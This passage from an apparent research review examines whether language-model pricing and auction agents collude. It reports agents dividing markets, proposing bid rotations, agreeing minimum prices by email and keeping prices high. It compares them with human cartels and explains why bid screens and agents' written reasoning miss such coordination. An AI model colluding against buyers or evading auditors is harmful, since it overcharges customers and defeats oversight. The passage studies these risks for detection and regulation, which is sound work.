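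Training against the cheating rival produced enforcement in only four of nine runs, and it was weak. Among the copies that kept their prices high, price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable, while cuts of 20% lost money. In two other runs, the copies undercut each other until prices fell to cost or below.

None of the language models discovered that they could respond to cheating with a price war, although this would have earned more than matching. They hardly ever tried it, so training could not reinforce it. When Tran and Yu inserted price wars into one in ten of the agent's responses to cheating, it learned to use them in all four runs, but in three it mostly used them only in situations like those where the researchers had inserted them. Q-learning programs, which try every price, discovered the strategy in 49 of 50 runs after about thirty times as much practice. Larger models might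 do better, but untrained models up to 50 times the size of Qwen3-0.6B tried it no more often.

### Correlated prices and talk of price wars

Fish and colleagues had already argued that their pricing agents reward and punish each other. Part of their evidence was a statistical analysis of prices. GPT-4 agents tended to charge less after a rival did, and this effect faded over several rounds. The pattern was stronger with the prompt that produced higher prices. Agents with this prompt also wrote more about avoiding price wars.

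To test whether an agent's written reasoning affected its prices, the researchers reset a run to an earlier point and replaced the reasoning with text from other runs that recommended avoiding price wars. The agent then charged substantially more. Because the researchers changed the text themselves, this result is better evidence than a correlation for their claim that concern about price wars helps keep prices high.

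But enforcement involves actual punishment as well as the fear of it. The reset experiment shows how an agent prices when its notes contain a warning about a price war, but not whether its rival would start one. The pair from tit-for-tat training shows that agents can refrain from undercutting each other even when neither would retaliate.

Correlated prices are ambiguous evidence of punishment because short-sighted sellers also follow each other's prices. Tran and Yu repeated the statistical analysis on gpt-oss-20b agents whose goal covered only the current round. These agents priced near the competitive level and had no reason to punish, yet their prices followed the rival's previous price about twice as strongly as GPT-4's had (coefficients of 0.21 and 0.10).

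The models' written reasoning was also an unreliable guide to whether they would retaliate. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and did retaliate, but other models mentioned them in up to 16% of responses without retaliating. In the trading market, Qwen3-8B agents that could message each other mostly proposed acting together, but none threatened to punish a defector or did so.

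Frequent talk of price wars is a poor guide to which models keep prices high. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) ran small models from four companies in four-seller pricing markets for 200 rounds each. DeepSeek agents mentioned price wars in 53% of rounds and Claude agents in only 4%. Yet four Claude sellers captured 79% of the extra profit available from a perfect cartel, compared with 24% for four DeepSeek sellers. This doesn't contradict the reset experiment, which compared different notes within a single model.

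Gemini markets captured 72% of the extra profit. But after round 30, across all their markets, Gemini sellers lowered their prices in response to a new undercut only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers only 18%. This suggests that prices can stay high with little retaliation. It is weaker evidence than a forced deviation would provide, because an undercut could be as small as one cent, and a seller may reasonably ignore such a small loss.

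Tran and Yu didn't test GPT-4, so the original claim about punishment could still be right for that model. Their GPT-5.2 results also partly support Fish and colleagues, since they used the same prompt and memory files and did find punishment. But the results undermine the practice of inferring punishment from prices or notes alone. Their test would also miss a seller that tolerates one low-priced round and punishes only repeated cheating.

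### Copies of one model

Two agents may also act alike because they run on the same model. Each would then do the same thing whether or not it had a rival. In the four-seller market, for example, every Gemini seller in every run opened at $3.00 and every Claude seller at $2.50, before any of them had seen a rival's price. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, prices stayed at $3.00, so far above the monopoly price of $2.05 that each firm earned less than half its competitive profit. In their notes, the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

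Similarity between copies can reduce the seller's revenue in a first-price auction even if nobody bids less on average. Suppose two bidders each bid between $0 and $1, with every amount equally likely. If their bids are independent, the higher bid averages 67 cents. If they always bid the same amount, the higher bid averages only 50 cents. If one always bids high when the other bids low, it averages 75 cents.

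Turn-taking would therefore backfire if each bidder had to keep the same overall mix of high and low bids. A real bid rotation avoids this because the chosen winner can also bid low, which changes the mix.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for such similarity in language models in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*. They gave 20 models from 19 developers three different prompts each, making 60 bidding agents, and had the agents bid for 200 made-up orders. They then removed the part of each bid that the order's visible features, such as size and urgency, could explain, and measured the correlation between the remainders.

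At a temperature of 0.3, the average correlation was 0.053 between two agents on the same model (95% interval 0.030 to 0.078) and 0.0001 between agents on different models. It varied by developer from −0.05 to 0.17. At a temperature of 1.0, which makes output more random, the correlation between agents on the same model was close to zero.

The effect is real on average but small. If the unexplained parts of two bids follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $10, a correlation of 0.053 lowers the expected winning bid by only about 15 cents. That is far too little to explain why the GPT-4 bidders in Fish and colleagues' auction paid only 77% of the item's value. But Xu and colleagues gave the copies different prompts. Most market experiments give both competitors the same prompt, so their agents may be more alike.

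An auditor who examined one bidder at a time couldn't detect this kind of dependence, because each bidder's own bids look normal. Comparing bidders is also difficult, because bids from ordinary pairs of bidders were often highly correlated in 24 days of real bids to assemble blocks of transactions for the cryptocurrency Ethereum. To keep false alarms at 5%, a screen would need a correlation threshold of at least 0.50.

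Nobody enforces this similarity. Xu and colleagues show that a bidder could gain by following the shared movement in bids less closely, so the pattern isn't an equilibrium. It isn't collusion by Tran and Yu's standard, but the seller still receives less.

Sellers also don't need to run on the same model for prices to be high. In Lee's experiment, sellers in markets with two Gemini and two Claude agents captured 92% of the extra profit a cartel would earn, more than in markets with four copies of either model. Across all the markets, mixing models made no significant difference.

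### Testing a divided market and a bid rotation

Researchers have not yet run the forced-deviation test on auctions or market division. The test would work well in the two-product market, because punishment there looks quite different from ordinary competition.

Suppose firm 1 makes only product A and firm 2 only product B, 60 units each, with the $40 and $50 costs from the main experiment. In a copy of the market, the program makes firm 1 produce 20 units of B for one round, which gains firm 1 $200. If firm 2 expects this to continue and cares only about its current profit, it will *reduce* its output of B to 50 units. If firm 2 makes that cut or changes nothing, it isn't enforcing the division.

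Firm 2 could punish firm 1 by entering product A in return. If firm 2 made 20 units of A in the next round, the price of A would fall from $70 to $60 and firm 1 would lose $600, three times what it had gained. Firm 2 would also earn an extra $200, as it could have in any earlier round, so entry alone would not show that it was punishing firm 1. Stronger evidence would be that firm 2 enters A in the copy but stays out in the original, and leaves again once firm 1 has kept to its own product for a while.

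If firm 1 stayed in B longer, firm 2 could punish it in a second way, by raising its own output there to 80 units. That would push the price down to $50 and leave firm 1 with no profit on B. Firm 2 would earn $450 less that round than with its most profitable reply, so the move would be hard to mistake for short-sighted competition.

The other checks apply here too. A firm whose goal covers only the current round would serve as one placebo, and a firm instructed to enter its rival's product after any intrusion would serve as a known punisher. Multiplying costs and prices by ten should leave the quantities unchanged. The test would also control for similarity between copies. The program changes only one firm's output, so a rival that had merely been acting alike would produce the same quantities in both versions.

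Suppose two bidders practice bid rotation, taking turns winning a $10 item for almost nothing in repeated first-price auctions. It is A's turn, but the program makes B outbid A. If both agents follow the rule that the last winner stands aside, A wins the next auction and they alternate from there. B profits from cheating because all its wins come one auction earlier, even though losing the next auction can look like a penalty.

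A would have to do more to deter B. It could take B's next two turns as well as its own, which would make cheating unprofitable if B's discount factor is at least about 0.68. It could also bid close to $10 for many auctions, leaving almost no profit for either agent. Researchers should therefore follow the copy for at least five or six auctions, since they can't tell a penalty from a change in the order by the first reply alone.

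If both bidders bid low instead of taking turns, the program could raise one bid from $4 to $5. A short-sighted rival that expected another $5 bid would offer $5.01 just to win, so that response would be weak evidence of punishment. A jump to $9 would be much better evidence, especially if the rival later returned to $4.

The test would be less useful in a second-price rotation, where a bidder gains nothing by outbidding the chosen winner's $10, even if no one retaliates. The double auction would also have to be changed for the test, because it has no competitive default and so gives a seller little reason to undercut.

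## How the agents' patterns compare with human cartels

Nobody has yet tested for punishment in auctions between language-model agents, but human bid-rigging cartels offer a comparison. Investigators have recovered some cartels' written rules, and economists have had volunteers bid against each other in laboratories, under conditions closer to those the agents faced. The court cases probably over-represent cartels that met and kept records, because those are easier to prove, so the laboratory experiments are the better guide to silent collusion.

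### Milk and asphalt

During the 1980s, dairies in Florida and Texas rigged the auctions for contracts to supply milk to schools, and courts in both states convicted them. *A Study of Collusion in First-Price Auctions* (Pesendorfer, 2000) found that the Texas cartel divided the market among its members, while the Florida cartel also used side payments to compensate members for not bidding.

Side payments let a cartel give each contract to the member that can supply it most cheaply. Suppose a contract would earn one dairy $20,000 and a more distant dairy $5,000. If the first takes the contract and pays the second $8,000 to stay out, both earn more than if the second had supplied the milk. Without payments, the cartel has to compensate the second dairy with other contracts. Pesendorfer shows that both methods are almost optimal for a cartel if there are enough contracts, probably because it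 can then give each member a fair share without often choosing a higher-cost supplier.

Road builders in the Swiss canton of Ticino had a more formal arrangement. *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (Wallimann, Imhof and Huber, 2020) describes how all 17 firms followed a two-page written agreement from January 1999 to March 2005. It covered every public tender and every private contract above 20,000 Swiss francs. Each week the members updated a priority list that put firms with a lot of recent work at the bottom. Distance to the site also mattered, especially for small contracts. After choosing a winner, the members agreed on the winner's price. According to the Swiss Competition Commission, the cartel raised prices by 30%.

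Every firm in the market belonged to the cartel, so the competition buyers saw was fake. Wallimann and colleagues have data on 149 of the rigged tenders, which drew 974 bids. One bid in each tender was meant to win, and the other 825, about 5.5 per tender, were cover bids.

More is known about how members of a second Swiss cartel, in the region of See-Gaster, chose their losing bids. The eight firms shared a table of upcoming contracts, where each put one star beside a contract it wanted and two stars beside one it wanted badly. The chosen winner then met the other bidders to settle prices, and the others generally bid at least 2–3% more. The firms discussed more than 400 contracts between 2004 and 2009.

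### Bids that carry a message

Some firms have divided markets without meeting. In many spectrum auctions, a government sells several licences at once through ascending bids that rivals can see. Some US bidders used the last three digits of their bids, which hardly affected the price, to identify themselves or to name a market where they would retaliate. *Collusion and equilibrium selection in auctions*, by Kwasnica and Sherstyuk, reports that the Federal Communications Commission fined one of these bidders, Mercury PCS, $650,000 in 1997.

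They also cite evidence that bidders in Germany's 1999 spectrum auction divided the market through their bids. Two firms split the ten blocks on sale. The size of a bid can work as an offer to divide the blocks. In an invented example, each new bid must be at least 10% higher than the last, and one firm opens with 100 on each of five blocks and 110 on each of the other five. If its rival raises the first five to 110 and leaves the rest alone, each firm holds five blocks at the same price and both can stop bidding.

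A bid that ends in a market's code number is clearer evidence of signalling than the one-cent price cuts in the double auction, because the code number has no competitive purpose.

Kwasnica and Sherstyuk tested whether volunteers could divide a market through bidding alone. The same volunteers bid against each other in up to 25 ascending auctions, each for two items, and didn't know when the series would end. Suppose the first bidder values item A at 38 and item B at 8, while the second values them at 36 and 29. Under competition, the first buys A for about 36 and the second buys B for about 8, so the seller receives about 44.

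In the collusive version, both start by bidding on A. When its price reaches 8, the second bidder can earn at most 27 by raising it to 9, but can earn 28 by taking B for 1, so it switches to B and both stop bidding. The seller receives 9, and the bidders earn 30 and 28 instead of 2 and 21. If either bidder keeps bidding, the other can return to competitive bidding within the same auction.

Most groups still competed. Kwasnica and Sherstyuk called a market collusive if the average price was below half the competitive prediction. When the two items were unrelated, 3 of 30 pairs of beginners met that standard, as did 10 of 18 pairs with experience from an earlier session. No group of five met it.

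The colluding pairs adapted their scheme to the market. When the items were unrelated, they split them in over 80% of auctions. In sessions where owning both items earned a bonus, they usually let one bidder buy both, often at low prices consistent with the bidders taking turns. Similarly, in Lin and colleagues' two-product market, agents with different costs specialised, but the agents in one published run with equal costs tended to share both markets.

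The agents seem to have divided markets more often than people did. In the 2026 re-run of the two-product market, 71% of runs showed strong or severe specialisation, while about 20% of all human pairs colluded. But the human figure counts only pairs with very low prices, while the agents' figure requires only specialisation, which firms with different costs would show to some extent even without colluding.

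### Talk and side payments in the laboratory

In *Collusion through Communication in Auctions*, Marina Agranov and Leeat Yariv had 388 people bid in pairs for a single item. Each bidder privately learned the item's value to them, which was equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100 cents. In some sessions the two could chat before bidding, and in others they could also send each other money afterwards. Nobody could enforce a promise to pay, and partners changed after every auction, so a purely selfish winner would have sent the other bidder nothing.

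In separate sessions, the same two people met repeatedly, and the game had a 10% chance of ending after each auction. The table shows the seller's average revenue in cents.

| | First-price | Second-price |
|---|---|---|
| One auction, no talk | 50.2 | 48.3 |
| One auction, talk | 36.5 | 28.3 |
| One auction, talk and payments | 8.7 | 8.0 |
| Repeated auctions, no talk | 51.7 | 38.3 |
| Repeated auctions, talk | 32.5 | 14.2 |

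In the single auctions, talk alone cut revenue by 27% in the first-price format and 41% in the second-price format. Talk with payments cut it by 83% in both. Most pairs who could make payments told each other their values, let the bidder with the higher value win for almost nothing, and shared the profit, most often with a payment of exactly half.

Payments helped because without them the losing bidder gets nothing from a low price. Withholding them also punished cheating within a single auction. When the price was close to zero, winners made a substantial payment in 85% of first-price and 77% of second-price auctions. When the price was higher, they did so in only 17% and 6%, so a loser who had pushed up the price was rarely paid.

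In the repeated auctions, much of the relevant chat was about taking turns. Taking turns hurt the bidders when the person whose turn it was valued the item less. When pairs could talk, the item went to the bidder with the higher value in 77% of repeated first-price auctions and 63% of repeated second-price ones, compared with 89% and 80% in single auctions without talk. The gap between the two formats is uncertain because there were only 13 such pairs in the first-price auctions and 15 in the second-price ones.

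### How the sizes compare

Whether people or agents colluded more depends on the benchmark. In the human auctions, theory predicts competitive revenue of 33.3 cents in both formats, but people who couldn't talk bid too much and paid about 50 cents. When people could talk in the first-price auction, revenue fell to 36.5 cents, still above the competitive prediction. By the standard researchers apply to language-model agents, this would not count as depressed bidding. When bidders could also pay each other, revenue was about 75% below the prediction.

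In Fish and colleagues' repeated first-price auction, the two silent GPT-4 bidders paid 23% less than the competitive price when their prompt reminded them about lower payments, and 1% less when it reminded them about winning. Silent human pairs in a repeated first-price auction paid 55% more than theory predicts. The agents reminded about lower payments were therefore much less competitive than people. But the agents had almost no profit to lose by bidding low, and the human bidders' private values changed every round, which makes a rival's low bid harder to interpret.

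In the double auction, a message channel raised GPT-4.1 sellers' average price from $87.71 to $90.52, which is 23% of the way to $100, the most that buyers would pay. In the human auctions, talk alone moved prices 27% and 41% of the way to zero, and the shift in the first-price format was similar in size to the agents'. The agents lost sales and earned less, but talk hardly changed how often the right bidder won the item in the human auctions, so those bidders kept most of what the seller lost.

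The effect of real cartels on prices varies widely. The Ticino cartel raised prices by 30%, while *Assessment of Collusion Damages in First Price Auctions* estimates the damage from a school-milk cartel in Ohio at about 7%. The GPT-5.2 sellers in Fish and colleagues' pricing market charged 22% more than the competitive price, which falls between the two. But a monopolist in the simulated market could charge only 31% more, so the percentage largely reflects how the researchers modelled the customers.

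### Which human practices the agents share

| Practice | Human examples | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing products or customers | Texas milk cartel, silent laboratory pairs | Seen without messages in the two-product market, proposed by email in the vending-machine competition |
| Taking turns | Laboratory pairs | Proposed in chat, with no published record that the turns took place |
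| Coordinating prices | European truck makers | A minimum price agreed by email, then undercut by a cent |
| Staying out for a chosen winner | Florida milk cartel | One ambiguous proposal in chat |
| Cover bids that mislead the buyer | Ticino, See-Gaster | Not found |
| Side payments between bidders | Florida milk cartel, laboratory pairs | Not found |

Human cartels with many members needed a lot of organisation to reach an agreement. The firms in See-Gaster, for example, met once or twice a month. The agents' agreements were much simpler, usually just a few prices for the next round or two. When agents couldn't talk, the difference in costs indicated which firm should take which product. Some human cartels used the same criterion openly. *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks* (Imhof, Viklund and Huber, 2025) describes a Finnish asphalt cartel that gave priority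 to members with a mixing plant in the region.

The agents also allocated wins more crudely than human cartels did. The sellers in Lech Mazur's chat market proposed a fixed order, much like the repeated laboratory pairs. Ticino's list took account of each firm's recent revenue, and the Finnish cartel set market shares in advance, much like the sharing by company size that the OECD describes in its 2025 guidelines. A fixed order is easy to agree on but wasteful when costs differ. It might also break down in a longer game, because a low-cost seller gives up more than its rivals do each time it sits out.

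Evidence on how people handle cheating is less clear than the theory suggests. Some of Kwasnica and Sherstyuk's volunteers bid more than an item was worth to them, apparently to punish a rival. Of the 79 people who did this in at least two auctions, only one was in a market that colluded, so the punishment seldom produced a cartel. At least 83% of these bids came after a rival had deviated, but they counted a rival as having deviated if that person had bid more than five experimental dollars on both items, as most competitive bidders would. In Tran and Yu's pricing test, only one of nine prompted language models, GPT-5.2, punished a price cut.

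The agents differ most from human cartels in concealment. Human cartels often use cover bids, but the agents submitted none in the experiments, where no buyer was looking at the losing bids. A simple way to test whether agents would disguise an agreement is to tell them that an auditor will examine the losing bids.

The agents also had little or no opportunity to make side payments. According to Agranov and Yariv, 148 of 438 US bid-rigging cases since 1994 explicitly mention transfers between bidders. Payments had by far the largest effect in their experiment. Results from agents that can only talk may therefore understate what agents with access to payments could do.

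Human cartels often end because of the law. Switzerland introduced fines for cartels in April 2004 with a one-year adaptation period, and the Ticino cartel stopped just before the year was up, escaping a fine of up to 30 million francs. The See-Gaster cartel stopped in June 2009 after the authorities searched firms in another canton. Agents in the two-product market responded similarly. A written ban without penalties changed their behaviour very little, while fines reduced specialisation. But the Ticino firms stopped before anyone had fined them, whereas most of the agents' runs still led to sanctions.

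Authorities also break up cartels by rewarding the first member to confess. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion this way, according to *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026). The closest parallel among the agents is GPT-5.6 Sol's complaint to the simulated management of the vending-machine competition. However, Sol had itself broken the agreement with its rival, and was asking management to punish the rival rather than confessing.

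### What screens built on human bids would miss

Competition authorities look for cartels using screens, which are statistics calculated from the bids in a tender. A common one is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the bids divided by their average. If three competing firms bid $100,000, $110,000 and $123,000, the coefficient is about 10%. If three cartel members instead bid $100,000, $102,500 and $104,000, it is about 2%. Cartel bids tend to be close together because the losers base their bids on the winner's price rather than their own costs.

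Statistical screens can work well on human cartels. In *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats*, Imhof and Wallimann (2021) correctly classified about 90% of groups of three firms in data from Switzerland, Japan and Italy. The Swiss Competition Commission opened the See-Gaster case mainly because of a statistical screen.

The same statistic could give the wrong result for language-model bidders. In Fish and colleagues' auction, both bidders value the item equally, so two competitive agents make almost identical bids, the coefficient is close to zero, and a screen would flag them. The average profit of the GPT-4 agents with the lower-payments reminder is consistent with bidding at random between 31% and 100% of the item's value. If they did bid that way, the coefficient would be about 30%, which looks competitive even though the seller loses nearly a quarter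 of the value. The Q-learning bidders made low, identical bids, so their coefficient would be zero and the screen could not distinguish them from competitive agents.

The problem can also arise outside artificial auctions with equal values. If competing firms use the same model and give it similar cost data, their honest bids may be closer together than bids written by different human estimators. A screen trained on human bids would then raise more false alarms. Theory also gives a reason to expect close bids from a real cartel. *Bidder collusion*, a 2007 paper by Marshall and Marx, shows that a ring in a first-price auction must have several members bid close together if it can't control their bids directly.

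Market division leaves even less to measure. Imhof and colleagues' method needs at least three bids per tender, and they say a cartel that relies only on bid suppression is difficult or impossible to detect from the distribution of bids. The method did poorly on the Ohio milk contracts, which drew an average of 3.2 bids in their data. In the two-product market, each product often had only one main supplier, and Fish and colleagues' auction had only two bidders. An authority would have to look instead at which firms stay out of which markets.

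A cartel is also harder to detect when outsiders bid alongside it. When Wallimann and colleagues added three simulated honest bids to each rigged Ticino tender, an older method based on two screens caught only 15% of the rigged tenders. Their own method, which calculates screens for every subgroup of three or four bids, correctly classified 67–84% of tenders in samples of the other Swiss data that included outsiders. A few colluding agents among human bidders or other software might be similarly hard to find.

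Some screens need only the names of the bidders and the winner. Villamil and Kertész (2026), in *Recurrent losers*, looked for firms that lose to a particular rival more often than expected by chance. They found 8,728 such relationships in about 200,000 Philippine public-works contracts. They acknowledge that a lasting cost advantage can produce the same pattern, so the screen could flag agents that have unequal costs but are not colluding.

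This test would also miss the rotation that language-model agents have proposed most clearly. Suppose two agents alternate perfectly over 20 tenders. Each wins ten, the number expected by chance, so neither looks like a recurrent loser. But the winner changes all 19 times, which would happen by chance in only about one in 520,000 such series. A screen for agents should therefore test the order of wins as well as the totals. Researchers could train such a screen on simulated markets, where they know which agents were able to communicate and can read what they wrote.

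### Agreement and parallel conduct

Under competition law, whether coordination between firms is illegal mostly depends on whether they agreed to it. In the US, competitors commit a crime under the Sherman Act if they agree to rig bids or divide a market, even if the plan fails. EU law prohibits such agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly coordinate without reaching a full agreement. Idowu and colleagues report that in 2025 the European Commission fined the delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo a total of €329 million for conduct that included dividing geographic markets.

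Firms are usually free to behave alike if each decides for itself. A firm may notice that a rival has stayed out of its territory and decide to stay out of the rival's in return. This principle helped the telephone companies in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*.

The agents' conduct in the chat-based experiments resembles a human cartel's agreement. If one sales manager had sent another the GPT-4o seller's message about taking turns, and the other had accepted, prosecutors would have strong evidence of bid rigging. The same is true of the minimum price that the vending-machine agents agreed on by email. A proposal that nobody accepts is weaker evidence, because one firm can't form an agreement alone, but it may still break other rules. Mercury PCS, for example, was fined for bids that invited collusion. Mazur's deals are different because they are between a buyer and a seller, who aren't competitors.

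The agents in the two-product market, the GPT-4 bidders and the GPT-5.2 sellers are closer to the telephone companies, because they exchanged no messages and their market histories contain only prices, quantities and results. If firms had independently deployed such agents, an authority would struggle to show an agreement, however much buyers paid.

Public signals fall in between. Idowu and colleagues describe a case in which container-shipping companies announced intended price rises. The European Commission made them stop publishing intentions they weren't bound to follow, but didn't fine them. Agents that learned to signal through their bids, as the firms in the German spectrum auction did, would raise the same difficulty.

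People also disagree about who is responsible when the agents do agree. A company is normally responsible for a deal made by its sales staff, but here it may have told the agent only to maximise profit, and nobody may have read the messages. Idowu and colleagues warn that penalties could be unfair to companies whose agents behave in ways that nobody programmed. But if companies weren't responsible, they could avoid cartel law by delegating their bids to software. The case for liability is much stronger if a company has seen its agent's messages and keeps using the agent.

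A shared model makes responsibility harder to assign. Two firms that independently license the same model have not agreed on anything, even if its copies bid alike. Responsibility might be assigned differently if the firms chose the model because they expected it to keep prices high, or if the supplier designed it to raise the profits of all its customers.

Public buyers may face these questions before the courts settle them. Some already require each bidder to certify that it has not consulted its competitors. A manager could do so in good faith without knowing that the company's agent had been messaging a rival's agent, so buyers would need to specify whether the certification covers contact between agents.
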